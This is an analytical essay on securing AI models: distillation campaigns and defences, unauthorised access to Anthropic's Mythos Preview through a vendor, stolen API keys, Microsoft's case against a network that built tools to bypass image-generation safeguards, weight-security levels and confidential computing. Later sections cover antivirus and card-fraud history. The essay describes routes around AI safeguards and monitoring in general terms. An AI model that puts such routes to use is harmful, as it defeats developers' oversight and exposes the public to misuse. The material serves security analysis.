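Other measures make the answers less useful to a distiller. Claude summarises its reasoning, and the American agencies advise companies to alter their replies subtly when they suspect distillation. Studies disagree on how well such measures work. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) found that instructing a model to rewrite the reasoning made it much less useful for training without making the original model's answers worse, but *DistillGuard* found defences that work on a model's output generally insufficient. Ma and colleagues were testing their own methods, and real opponents adapt. According to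 the NSA, CISA and FBI, the Chinese companies already run quality checks on what they collect to detect tampering.

The best evidence that defences against distillation work is Anthropic's report that Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities and gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu then turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's top model, whose safeguards its staff thought weaker. Better protection at one company can therefore push distillers towards another, which gives the labs a reason to share what they know.

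The labs did nearly all this work themselves. Google credits its own AI and threat intelligence teams. Anthropic built its own classifiers and names no security vendor. The developer of a copied model bears much of the loss, so it has a strong reason to pay for protection. It also controls what the model shows and can see traffic across all its accounts. To give an outside firm the same view, a lab would have to hand over customers' conversations, which are among its most sensitive data.

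AI companies could more easily contract out identity checks, because the firm doing them wouldn't need to see any conversations. Outside firms might also sell a service that detects proxy networks from payment and connection data. Neither service would prevent distillation from transcripts bought from a reseller whose customers look genuine.

Some observers doubt that any private defence will be enough. Just Security calls the labs' efforts triage, because a company caught distilling faces almost no penalty. It proposes trade restrictions followed by financial sanctions. The April memo offered milder help, such as sharing information and developing best practices. Uren expects these steps to make some difference but not to stop the campaigns, and would rather tighten export controls on advanced chips.

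### Whether distillation is illegal

Distillation is not illegal in itself, and AI companies everywhere use it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' outputs to develop competing models, but breaking those terms is not necessarily a crime. Just Security considers two possible charges under American law. In a trade-secrets case, prosecutors would have to show that a model's answers, which the company sells to the public, can be secrets. A charge of unauthorised computer access may fit better, because it would rest on the false accounts rather than the copying. Either charge would be hard to enforce against people in China.

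At private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials described distillation as a standard technique, according to an American official cited by AsiaOne. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no specific commitments. Chinese officials have rejected the accusations in public. After the September advisory, ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) quoted a foreign ministry spokesperson who attributed China's progress to its own technological strength.

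Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, who accuses American companies of trying to "kick away the ladder" behind them. Tian formerly headed a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later, but this connection does not invalidate his complaint. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that American AI companies face lawsuits from artists, authors and publishers over their own training data. Fortune reports that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one in which authors accused it of downloading books from pirate libraries. These lawsuits weaken the companies' moral case, though they do not excuse stolen credit cards or fake accounts.

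### How much it explains

An American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Some evidence of distillation comes from sources other than the accusers. Reuters based its November investigation on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, which describe training on American models' outputs. An earlier investigation, AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), drew on more than 80 papers and patents. These documents show that distillation is widespread in China, but not how many exchanges or fake accounts were involved. Those figures come from the accusers'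 data, and Anthropic has used them to argue for the chip export controls it already supported.

Even exact counts of exchanges would not show how much Chinese companies gained. The Shanghai researchers found a use for about 5,000 answers, and Anthropic says its own experiments produced large improvements with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. Beyond some point, extra exchanges may add little, so Alibaba did not necessarily gain more than six times as much as Moonshot.

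ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, offers a partial comparison. Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, reports that the company's founder barred researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted that progress would be slower. This suggests he expected distillation to save time, but doesn't indicate how much. Training the same model with and without the American data would be a better test, but only the Chinese companies could do this with their own models, and they have little reason to publish the results.

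## Stolen access and stolen weights

Criminals routinely steal access to hosted AI models by using other people's logins and keys. No theft of a leading hosted model's weights appears to have been publicly confirmed, but a thief would have good reason to keep it secret.

### The Mythos Preview case

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company offered it only to selected organisations. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement.

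Bloomberg relied on an anonymous source, who supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration. A longer extract on Slashdot, a technology news site, describes the forum as a channel on the chat service Discord whose members hunt for information about unreleased models. The source had done contract work evaluating Anthropic's models and so had permission to use some of them. The group guessed Mythos's online location from the format Anthropic had used for other models. It knew that format from a data breach at Mercor, a startup that helps AI developers train their models.

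The source said the group wanted to play with new models and had not given Mythos any hacking tasks. Members built simple websites with it instead, partly to avoid detection. The source also claimed that the group could access other unreleased Anthropic models.

Anthropic confirmed much less. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the company was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. Anthropic had seen no sign that the activity went beyond the vendor or affected its own systems.

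In August, Anthropic published a fuller account of what was probably the same incident. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), an outsider told Anthropic in April that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors (firms whose workers write and grade training examples) had exploited a flaw to get an API key. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of learning about it, and says nobody took weights or customer data.

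Anthropic's account matches Bloomberg's story on the month, the model and the route through a vendor, and the two weeks match the time between the announcement and Bloomberg's report. The accounts differ on the method. Bloomberg described an educated guess and Anthropic described a flaw and a key, but the group could have needed all three.

The demonstration is good evidence that the group had access. The evidence that the group did nothing harmful is weaker, because it comes from a participant with an obvious interest in saying so. That claim is consistent with Anthropic's September review of misuse up to August, which described no hacking with Mythos. The claim about other unreleased models remains unconfirmed.

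In Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (2026), David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, concludes that if members of a random forum got access, China must already have done so, but he offers no direct evidence. He argues more convincingly that a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the approved organisations probably had access.

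### A supplier as the way in

The group did not have to get past Anthropic's own defences. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) describes the case as a failure of vendor security as much as of Anthropic's control over its model. That is fair, but Anthropic chose the vendors and decided what their workers could access.

A second, much larger failure on the same platforms lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, when Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on any traffic from its human-feedback vendors. About 50,000 people had this access and produced around 133 million exchanges. The vendors had vetted these people, but often only lightly, and Anthropic acknowledges that a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of them.

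The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off logging of anything they would have flagged. Anthropic later used another model to search the saved conversations, and it marked 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate red teaming. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

A vendor of this kind has less reason to spend money on security than Anthropic does. If an outsider misuses a restricted model, the vendor risks mainly its contract, while Anthropic's reputation suffers and the victims may have no connection to either company. Anthropic can use the contract to give the vendor more reason to invest in security, and it now sets requirements that outside partners must meet before they can run unreleased models without the usual cybersecurity safeguards.

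Detection is harder to fix. In IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), the security specialist Jake Williams criticises Anthropic for not noticing the group. Someone building a simple website through a contractor's account looks much like a contractor at work, so monitoring for harmful requests would not have helped. Anthropic needed to notice that the account had no legitimate reason to use this model. Summer Fowler, another specialist IANS quotes, recommends separating vendors' systems from one another, using passwords and keys that expire quickly, and logging which model each person uses and why. Independent firms already sell tools for all of this to companies outside AI.

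### The trade in stolen keys

Most people who steal AI access want to use it or sell it. Security Affairs, summarising Google's February 2026 threat report, describes a black market in API keys, which criminals often take from poorly secured open-source AI platforms. The seller of Xanthorox, a product on the criminal market, advertised it as a custom-built AI for malware and phishing, but it ran on commercial and open-source models.

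The customer whose key was stolen usually bears the loss first. In 2024 the security company Sysdig named the practice "LLMjacking" and estimated that, in the worst case, a thief who used a stolen cloud account up to its limits could cost the victim more than $46,000 a day. Later that year Sysdig estimated over $100,000 a day for a newer, more expensive model.

Thieves earn far less than their victims lose. In early 2025 Sysdig found a reseller offering a month's access for $30 and a proxy that had run up almost $50,000 in charges in four and a half days. A reseller would need more than 1,600 subscribers at $30 to take in that much. A thief can still profit at that price because they pay nothing for the access they sell.

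These figures come from a company that sells cloud security, and they describe individual cases, so they don't show how large the trade is. Providers know more, since customers complain to them about unexpected bills, but they have little reason to publish the total. If a provider cancels the charges, it bears the loss itself and has a stronger reason to prevent the next theft.

In the best-known lawsuit, filed in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a network it calls Storm-2139. It alleged that they had collected customers' keys, used them to access its Azure OpenAI service, and built software that helped paying users get around the safeguards on image generation. Some users made nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities.

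The court let Microsoft seize a website that the network relied on. Some members then blamed one another in messages to Microsoft's lawyers, and others published the lawyers' personal details. In February 2025 Microsoft named four alleged developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing to refer people to the police in several countries. The suit disrupted one network, but few customers could have brought it, because each would have had only its own bill to investigate, whereas Microsoft could compare the misuse of keys across many accounts.

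Preventing key theft suits independent firms better than stopping distillation does. Customers want to avoid paying for a thief's usage, and they can let an outsider search their code for exposed keys without involving the AI provider. Several firms sell such searches, but they compete with GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting service, which scans public code for free and alerts many of the companies that issued the keys. Spending limits are another cheap defence, since they cap the losses from a stolen key.

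### RAND's five security levels

Replacing a stolen key takes minutes. Nothing comparable works for stolen weights, because the thief has a complete copy.

Many of the terms now used to discuss protecting weights come from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. They identified 38 ways to attack weights, including bribing employees, exploiting software flaws and tampering with hardware before delivery. They also defined five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker it would probably stop.

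| Level | Strongest attacker it should stop | Assumed resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professionals | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations | 100 experts, a year, up to $10 million |
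| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

The budgets understate what the last two attackers can do, because a state agency also has existing hacking tools, legal protection for its staff and sometimes control of communications networks. The RAND researchers considered SL5 impossible at the time and expected it to take at least five years and help from national security agencies.

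These levels are hard to verify because they describe an outcome. An inspector can confirm that a company requires hardware security keys, but can only estimate whether the company would withstand a year-long attack by 100 experts.

### Where the labs stand

Anthropic uses its own scale, the AI Safety Levels. It introduced the third level, ASL-3, in May 2025 and said its purpose was to protect weights from non-state attackers. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of Anthropic's report, reports that the standard covers criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but excludes sophisticated insiders and states that can combine several previously unknown flaws. ASL-3 therefore resembles RAND's SL3, though RAND included insiders at that level.

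Anthropic lists ten controls. One limits how fast data can leave its systems, which works because weights are very large. If a model's weights took up one terabyte and a thief could send out only one megabyte a second, the theft would take more than 11 days, giving Anthropic time to notice. Another requires two people to approve access to the weights, so that a single bribed employee can't take them. Anthropic also allows only approved programs to run on certain machines and makes staff with powerful cloud accounts log in again every hour. It has withheld caveats about six of the ten controls without saying which six, so outsiders can't tell how completely it applies any one of the ten.

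Anthropic says in the same blog that neither it nor any other frontier developer can currently keep out the attackers it treats as out of scope. Its admission about itself is credible because it is unflattering. Anthropic knows less about its rivals' security, but they have not published evidence to the contrary.

Other labs have described goals more than results. In early 2025 Google DeepMind recommended protection roughly equivalent to SL2 for models that passed its thresholds for hacking or weapons, and up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework called for halting development of any model that reached its "critical" capability level until the company had specified adequate security. Outsiders cannot tell from either document which attackers the company could stop today.

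Anthropic expects the problem to get harder. It is adding computing capacity from suppliers whose security varies, and attackers can use better AI. Identity checks and defences against distillation also make it harder to get a model's abilities by other means, so stealing the weights becomes more attractive. This last effect is plausible, but so far distillers have found it easier to open new accounts or move to another company's model.

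### Known leaks and the silence about theft

The confirmed leaks of weights involve models that their developers had already shared. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly online. In early 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a version of one of the French company's older models. As with Mythos, the leaks began with people outside the company who had legitimate access.

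Insiders have stolen other valuable material. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. While secretly working with companies in China, Ding had copied confidential files that covered the chips and software used to train models in Google's AI data centres, but not the models' weights.

Google reported in February 2026 that state-backed hacking groups had not breached frontier models, according to Security Affairs. This is only mildly reassuring, because the report covers only what Google's analysts could see. A developer might never notice that its weights had been stolen, since copying them leaves the original in place, and a state that stole them would gain nothing by announcing it.

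### What confidential computing protects

Companies commonly encrypt data when they store it and when they send it over a network. A processor normally has to decrypt the data to work on it, and at that point someone who controls the machine may be able to copy it. Confidential computing removes much of this risk. The processor sets aside an isolated area that the machine's operator cannot read, and encrypts whatever it keeps in ordinary memory. Nvidia has built this feature into its AI chips since the H100 generation, which reached customers in 2022 and 2023.

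To protect weights, a developer would proceed roughly as follows:

1. The developer sends encrypted weights to a data centre.
2. The chip there produces a signed statement, called an attestation, of exactly what software it has loaded.
3. The developer's key server compares the statement with a list of approved software.
4. If they match, the server releases the decryption key to the isolated area, and the model can run.

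A cloud company's administrator, or a hacker who has taken over the rest of the machine, should then see only encrypted weights. This helps a lab that runs its models in many other companies' data centres. The same method can protect a customer's data from the company running the model. *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems* (Kovacs, 2026) describes Opaque's technology in those terms.

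Confidential computing would not have stopped the Mythos group. The system would have decrypted the weights and answered the group's requests while keeping the weights safe. Attacks that use stolen keys or distillation also rely on answers that the model is supposed to give. Confidential computing also fails if the approved software has a flaw that leaks the weights, or if an insider can add malicious software to the approved list.

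Physical access is another weakness of confidential computing. In 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing less than $1,000, attached to a server's memory connections. They extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors and could then forge attestations, including ones that systems with Nvidia's chips rely on. The attacker needs to get inside the server, which would stop most criminals but not necessarily a state that can recruit a technician. These limits support RAND's recommendation to use confidential computing as one of several measures.

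### Few buyers and very strong attackers

A lab whose weights are stolen loses much of what it spent on training, so it has a strong reason to protect them. But it does not bear the whole loss, because a thief could use the model to harm other people.

There are also very few labs. Suppose a specialised product costs $200 million to develop. A vendor with ten customers has to charge each $20 million to recover the cost, while one with a million customers has to charge only $200. If two of the ten labs build their own version, the price for the others rises to $25 million. Chipmakers and cloud providers can recover their development costs more easily because banks, hospitals and governments also buy confidential computing.

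Many of Anthropic's ten controls are ordinary security products or use them. Hardware security keys and software that detects unusual activity have many other customers, so independent firms would supply them even without AI labs. The specialised part of the market is smaller and is more expert work than products. For example, Anthropic worked with the security firm Pattern Labs (now Irregular) on a 2025 study of how to run models with confidential computing.

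If a lab hires an outside firm to protect its weights, and the firm's software runs on the machines that hold them, an attacker can target the firm instead of the lab, as the forum group did with Anthropic's vendors. Expert advisers need less access, but the lab cannot easily judge their advice, especially because a state might steal the weights without the lab noticing.

A private vendor that promised to protect a lab from the strongest states would have to defeat operations that might cost up to $1 billion. No ordinary security firm could compensate the lab if it failed, and much of what is known about how states attack is secret. Anthropic plans to do some of the research itself. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) quotes the company's commitment to "moonshot R&D for security" against the world's best-resourced attackers, which it intends to complete before its models can greatly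 accelerate AI research. Mowshowitz doubts that this and the other planned measures will be enough, and notes that the protection of Anthropic's weights is still at ASL-3.

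## Antivirus software, from the first PC viruses to a free Windows feature

The first antivirus firms had tens of millions of possible customers, because anyone with a PC could lose their own files to a virus, while a company selling protection for model weights has perhaps ten. Independent firms began selling antivirus software within about two years of the first PC virus. They held most of the consumer market for two decades, until Microsoft began offering a similar product for free.

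### The first firms

Two brothers in Pakistan wrote Brain, the first virus for the IBM PC, in 1986. A virus is a program that copies itself, in Brain's case onto floppy disks used in an infected machine. Brain did little damage, but some later viruses did more. Jerusalem, for example, deleted any program that a user ran on a Friday the 13th.

Antivirus vendors began to appear in 1988, according to *A Brief History of PC Viruses* by Alan Solomon, who ran one of them, the British company S&S. The vendors were small, often charged only £5 or $10, and sold few copies because most people had never come across a virus. Peter Norton, a well-known maker of PC software, called viruses an urban legend. S&S wrote its own toolkit after an outbreak of the Jerusalem virus kept dozens of people at a large financial institution busy for days.

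Fear of viruses brought larger companies into the market. In 1989 the press warned of Datacrime, a virus that hardly anyone had. The Dutch police sold a $1 detector for it, then had to replace the first version because of false alarms. Dutch businesses asked IBM what it was doing about viruses, and IBM released a scanner it had written for its own use, for $35 according to Kaspersky's *Year 1989*. Symantec launched Norton AntiVirus in December 1990, two years after Peter Norton had doubted that viruses existed. Several other companies followed in 1991, but Solomon says most were relabelling another firm's scanner.

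Early antivirus firms needed no help from Microsoft or IBM, because the PC's operating system let any program read every file and viruses spread so freely that samples were easy to get. An outside firm trying to detect misuse of a hosted AI model lacks both that kind of access and an easy supply of samples.

### Signatures and updates

Early scanners looked for signatures, short sequences of bytes that identify a particular virus. An analyst took the virus apart, chose a sequence of perhaps 24 bytes unlikely to occur in anything else, and added it to a list. The scanner searched each file and the start-up area of each disk for every sequence on the list.

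Some vendors copied their signatures from a newsletter, from IBM's scanner or from a competitor's product, which made the market cheap to enter. Polymorphic viruses made this much harder. Such a virus encrypts itself differently in each copy, and the short code that decrypts it varies too. In the first ones, which Mark Washburn wrote in 1990, the longest usable signature was two bytes. If bytes were random, a given pair would appear on average once every 65,536 positions, so a scanner looking for it would falsely flag about half of all clean 50,000-byte files. Vendors had to write special code for each polymorphic virus, and many lacked the staff. Around 1993, Solomon estimated that the world had 10 to 15 first-class antivirus researchers.

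A signature also works only against a virus that someone has already analysed. The computer scientist Fred Cohen had proved that no program can tell with certainty whether a given file is a virus, so no vendor could ever sell a finished product. The number of known viruses rose from 200 or 300 at the end of 1990 to about 1,000 a year later. If each new one took a working day to analyse, they would have occupied three analysts for the whole year. Customers with old signatures were exposed to newer viruses. *Michelangelo fiasco* (Rosenberger, 1992) records that Intel shipped 839 infected copies of a network program because its antivirus software could not detect a recent virus.

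The need for updates gave vendors something to sell after the first purchase. In February 1992, *Michelangelo Virus Is Alive and Virulent, Waiting for March 6* (Magid, 1992) listed three leading programs at $99 to $149.95 and noted that vendors sent out updates on disks and through dial-up bulletin boards. Once home internet connections became common, around the end of the 1990s, the programs could download new signatures automatically. The big consumer firms then sold each program with a year of updates and charged for renewal.

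Subscriptions paid for the continuing analysis, but they also earned money from customers who forgot to cancel. In 2009 Symantec and McAfee each paid New York State $375,000 to settle complaints that they had renewed subscriptions without making the charges clear.

### The Michelangelo scare

The Michelangelo virus destroyed data on an infected PC if the owner started the machine on March 6. In January 1992 a computer maker admitted that it had shipped up to 500 infected machines. Within weeks, news agencies reported that the virus had infected five million computers worldwide.

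The figure came from John McAfee, whose company was the largest seller of antivirus programs. Smith reports in *The Little Virus That Didn't* that McAfee based it on a study of 600 sites and later said he had given reporters a range of 50,000 to 5 million. Charles Rutstein, a researcher at a security consulting group, had told reporters to expect no more than 10,000.

Afterwards McAfee also put the number of damaged computers at about 10,000. He based this on roughly 500 calls from victims, which he guessed made up 5% of the total. AT&T lost data on two of its roughly 250,000 PCs. McAfee credited people's precautions for limiting the damage, and they must have helped. But Trend Micro's *The Michelangelo Virus, 25 Years Later* notes that later research found other viruses far more often, which suggests that Michelangelo was never common enough to justify a forecast of millions.

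The scare increased sales of antivirus software. IBM reported that shops had run out of it. According to Smarter MSP, a trade blog, one seller, Parsons Technology, sold 50,000 antivirus programs in two years, 16% of them in February 1992. That month's 8,000 sales were more than four times the average for the other months.

Some of the benefit went to people who paid nothing. Symantec gave more than 250,000 people a free tool that removed only Michelangelo. McAfee let people try his software before paying, and he said the coverage cost him money in the short term because so many non-paying users called for help. Even so, his company expected revenue of more than $20 million that year and went public in October.

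### Why users could not judge a scanner

When a scanner finds nothing, either the machine is clean or the scanner has missed something. Solomon describes how this misled people whose PCs had Tequila, a polymorphic virus of 1991. Suppose a scanner found 99% of the infected files. The user cleaned them, and the virus spread again from the other 1%. After enough rounds, the only infected files left were ones the scanner could not detect, and the user concluded that the virus was gone. Buyers who cannot tell when a scanner has missed a virus cannot easily judge its quality, which can create a market for lemons.

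Magazine reviews often didn't help buyers choose a good product. Harley (2017), in *The (testing) world turned upside down*, recalls a 1993 article on how to make a good product look bad. Its methods included leaving out the product's best features and testing with imitation viruses, which a good scanner correctly ignores. One reviewer called a product the best on the market even though it raised so many false alarms that it was unusable.

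Specialist testers did better. Virus Bulletin, a British newsletter launched in 1989 with sponsorship from the antivirus company Sophos, introduced its VB100 award in 1998. To earn it, a product had to detect every sample on the WildList, a collection of viruses researchers had found on users' machines, and raise no false alarms on clean files. AV-TEST in Germany and AV-Comparatives in Austria published broader comparisons.

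eWeek reported that 17 of 37 products failed the VB100 test on Windows Vista, including those of McAfee, Trend Micro and Sophos, even though vendors could get the same samples the test used. Few buyers could have found this out themselves. Sophos was the test's early sponsor, so the fact that its product failed is good evidence that the test was independent of the company.

Passing a test based on the WildList became less useful to buyers as evidence of protection. *AV industry commments on anti-malware testing* (Abrams, 2007) reports that vendors and testers at a workshop in Iceland agreed almost unanimously that the WildList no longer showed how well a product protected its users. The discussions led in 2008 to the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), in which vendors and testers agree on guidelines.

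### Gaming the tests

Good test results sold products, so vendors looked for the easiest way to get them. Corrons and Zwienenberg (2016), who both worked for vendors, give examples in *Anti-malware testing undercover*. Some products recognised a virus only if the file had the kind of name that testing labs used. Others stopped scanning when they detected that a lab was measuring their speed.

Vendors also pressured the testers, and some threatened to sue. One vendor whose product had failed offered a lab a large sum for a certificate. The lab refused, but another lab soon certified the product, much as Anderson found with Common Criteria evaluators. Publishers could also distort honest results. Two magazines in different countries used the same lab data, and the product that came first in one came last in the other. A vendor that moved up to first place was advertising heavily in the magazine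 that ranked it first.

In 2015 three testing labs withdrew the year's certifications from Qihoo 360, a Chinese vendor. The Register's *CHEATER! Test labs out AV vendor for using rival's engine* (2015) reports that Qihoo had sent the labs versions that used a detection engine from its rival Bitdefender, while its customers got Qihoo's own engine by default. Qihoo denied supplying a different version and left the tests. A week later another Chinese company, Tencent, lost its certifications for submitting products tuned for the tests (iTnews' *Security vendor Tencent found cheating in tests*).

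Testing improved as the better labs moved from having products scan folders of old viruses to exposing complete products to the attacks a user might meet. The easiest way to score well was then often to protect people better. Performance tests led vendors to speed up software notorious for slowing computers down, although some did it by scanning less.

Funding remains a weakness of the tests because vendors often pay to take part, and Harley doubts that the public would ever pay instead. On balance, the tests exposed poor products well but were much less reliable for ranking good ones.

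### Fake antivirus

At the extreme, fake antivirus programs offered no protection at all. They showed alarming, invented scan results and asked for payment to remove the supposed viruses. Some also blocked the user's other programs until the user paid. The trick worked because real products also interrupted people with warnings they couldn't check.

The best-known seller, Innovative Marketing, had a call centre in Ohio and about 600 employees, most of them in an office complex in Kyiv. MIT Technology Review, citing a McAfee researcher, reports that the company received 4.5 million orders in 11 months of 2008. At $35 an order, that comes to nearly $158 million, several times what McAfee had expected to earn in the year of the Michelangelo virus.

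### Microsoft's free product

Microsoft first included antivirus software with its operating system in 1993. It got the program from Central Point, which had entered the market in 1991. The program recognised 1,234 viruses but had no built-in way to update itself, so it soon fell behind, and the independent vendors survived.

Microsoft tried again in 2006 with a paid subscription called OneCare. Seltzer (2008) recalls in *The Anti-Malware Certification Problem* that OneCare was derided when it failed a WildList test in 2007. Microsoft replaced it with the free Security Essentials in 2009, and in 2012 built the same protection into Windows 8 as Windows Defender.

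The free product was not very good at first. AV-TEST refused to certify Security Essentials in late 2012, but by 2019 it was giving Defender full marks. Microsoft had reason to keep paying for the work, since infections damaged Windows' reputation. It could also collect reports of new malware from a huge number of machines, and it spent almost nothing to supply each extra user.

Rivals objected to the advantage this gave Microsoft. Kaspersky complained to Russian and European competition authorities that Windows 10 favoured Defender. It dropped the complaints in 2017 after Microsoft agreed to changes, but Defender remained part of Windows.

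Independent consumer antivirus firms were already under pressure from their own free products. Avira, a German company that gave away a basic version, made only about €1.6 million in profit on revenue of €69 million in 2017. Avast, which also offered free antivirus software, made additional money by selling its users' browsing data. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission fined Avast $16.5 million and barred it from selling such data for advertising.

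Many of the consumer firms merged. Norton, Avast, AVG and Avira now belong to one company, Gen Digital, which also sells VPNs and identity theft protection. It had revenue of nearly $4 billion in the year to March 2025. The consumer business therefore survived Microsoft's free antivirus software, though the remaining firms depend less on detecting viruses.

### Detection and response for companies

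Signatures could not help businesses detect a hacker who was inside the network using a stolen password and the administrators' own tools, because such an attack may leave no malicious file to find. Endpoint detection and response products record what programs do on each computer and send the records to a central service. If a word processor starts copying passwords, for example, the service raises an alert, and an analyst can cut that computer off from the network.

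CrowdStrike, founded in 2011, built its business on this approach and has since bought AI security start-ups. Its customers pay an annual fee for each machine, and many also pay for CrowdStrike's staff to monitor the alerts. A large company can judge such a service better than a household can judge a scanner, because it can run two products side by side and hire people to attack them.

The older firms found the change difficult. A former Symantec executive says in a Stanford interview, *What is the history of security software* (STVP, 2024), that an acquisition worth about a billion dollars turned the company towards business customers. In 2019 Symantec sold its business division to Broadcom for $10.7 billion and kept the consumer products. McAfee made a similar split in 2021.

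Microsoft followed the specialists here too and now sells its own detection and response service. Independent firms still have the advantage of covering customers' other systems as well as Windows. But relying on one firm is risky. In July 2024 a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

### Whether infections fell

Sales are a poor measure of how much harm antivirus software prevented. They rose sharply because of the Michelangelo virus, which few people had, and Innovative Marketing took millions of orders for products that left customers worse off. Measuring the benefit requires watching real users, which researchers have seldom done.

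*A Clinical Study of Risk Factors Related to Malware Infections* (Lalonde Lévesque, Nsiempba and colleagues, 2013) followed 50 people in Montreal for four months. Each participant bought a cheap laptop that came with Trend Micro's antivirus program and tools that recorded the laptop's use, and got the price back for completing the study. Every month the researchers checked the laptops for malware the antivirus program had missed.

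The program detected threats on 19 of the 50 laptops (38%). The researchers found another 18 threats that it had missed, on 10 laptops (20%). Nine were adware, which shows unwanted advertising, and seven were other unwanted software. Only one, a fake antivirus program, was definitely malware, and one more was suspected malware.

The researchers concluded that at least 38% of users would have been infected without the software. That claim is too strong, because some people would never have opened the infected files. The study had no unprotected group for comparison, and with only 50 people, the true share of users who encounter a threat could be from about 26% to 52%. Trend Micro helped pay for the study. The results still suggest that the program stopped many threats in ordinary use and that most of what it missed was a nuisance.

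In 2009, the security company SurfRight reported that its scanner had examined more than 100,000 computers and found infections on 32% of those with up-to-date antivirus software and 46% of the rest. The gap is smaller than vendors' advertising would suggest, and part of it may be because people who keep their software up to date are more careful in other ways. Both rates are probably too high, since people often run an extra scanner when they already suspect an infection.

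Antivirus software probably reduced infections, but by an unknown amount. A large industry existed for two decades before anyone ran even a small trial like the one in Montreal. Some of the clearest improvements came from changes to Windows itself. At least 17 of the threats in that trial arrived on portable storage such as USB sticks. Many viruses spread that way because Windows automatically ran a program on a stick when someone plugged it in. In 2011 Microsoft sent out an update that turned this off on older versions of Windows, and within months it reported that infections by malware of this type had fallen by more than half.

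## Payment card fraud and the firms that detect it

A bank usually learns which frauds its checks missed because customers read their statements and complain, whereas an antivirus user may never learn what the scanner missed. Laws and contracts determine whether the bank, the shop or the customer pays for the fraud, and those rules have strongly influenced which security products the industry buys.

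### Disputed withdrawals in America and Britain

Anderson first compared American and British cash machine disputes in *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993). The American rule came out of a lawsuit in which Dorothy Judd said she had not made several withdrawals that Citibank had charged to her account, and Citibank insisted that she must have. The judge ruled that Citibank could not rely on the claim that its systems were infallible, because customers had no way to disprove it. The Federal Reserve then required banks to refund disputed withdrawals unless they could prove fraud by the customer.

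British bankers thought that requiring banks to refund disputed withdrawals, unless they could prove the customer's claim was fraudulent, would bring an avalanche of false claims, according to Anderson's *Liability and Computer Security* (1994). In America, which had such a rule, false claims cost the average bank about $15,000 a year. British banks told customers who complained that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative had robbed them. When a policeman named John Munden complained about six withdrawals totalling £460, his bank had him prosecuted for attempted deception without properly investigating them. He was convicted and won his appeal only in 1996.

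Denying every claim also made theft by bank staff easier. Employees who stole cards and PINs mostly used them near the victim's home. The banks reasoned that a computer fault would produce disputed withdrawals all over the country, so they blamed the customer for withdrawals near home. Employees therefore knew they were unlikely to be caught. The banks also kept no central record of complaints, so they could not see patterns of fraud.

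Liability affected what the banks bought as well as how much they spent. British banks bought hardware security modules, locked devices that handle PINs so that the bank's own programmers never see them. Most American banks encrypted PINs in ordinary software. Anderson concluded that the British devices were for "due diligence rather than security", since a bank could cite them when it fought a claim. American banks in high-risk cities such as New York put cameras on their cash machines that could show who had made a withdrawal.

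### How strong the comparison is

Anderson learned about the British failures in detail by interviewing former bank employees and criminals and reading victims' statements, though he did so as an expert for customers suing the banks. His account of how the banks' denials protected dishonest staff is convincing.

The claim that the refund rule made America safer is weaker, because nobody knew how common the British problem was. In 1992 a minister said that errors affected at most two withdrawals a day out of three million. During the lawsuit the official figure rose to 1 in 34,000, and Anderson guessed 1 in 10,000, or about 300 a day. The highest estimate was 150 times the lowest, so any comparison with another country could only be rough.

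Anderson recalled in 2012 that he had noticed the gap in spending but was still puzzled by it in 2000, when Hal Varian suggested that the cause was moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. Anderson's later survey with Tyler Moore, *Information Security Economics*, says only that this "may have been" the reason, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

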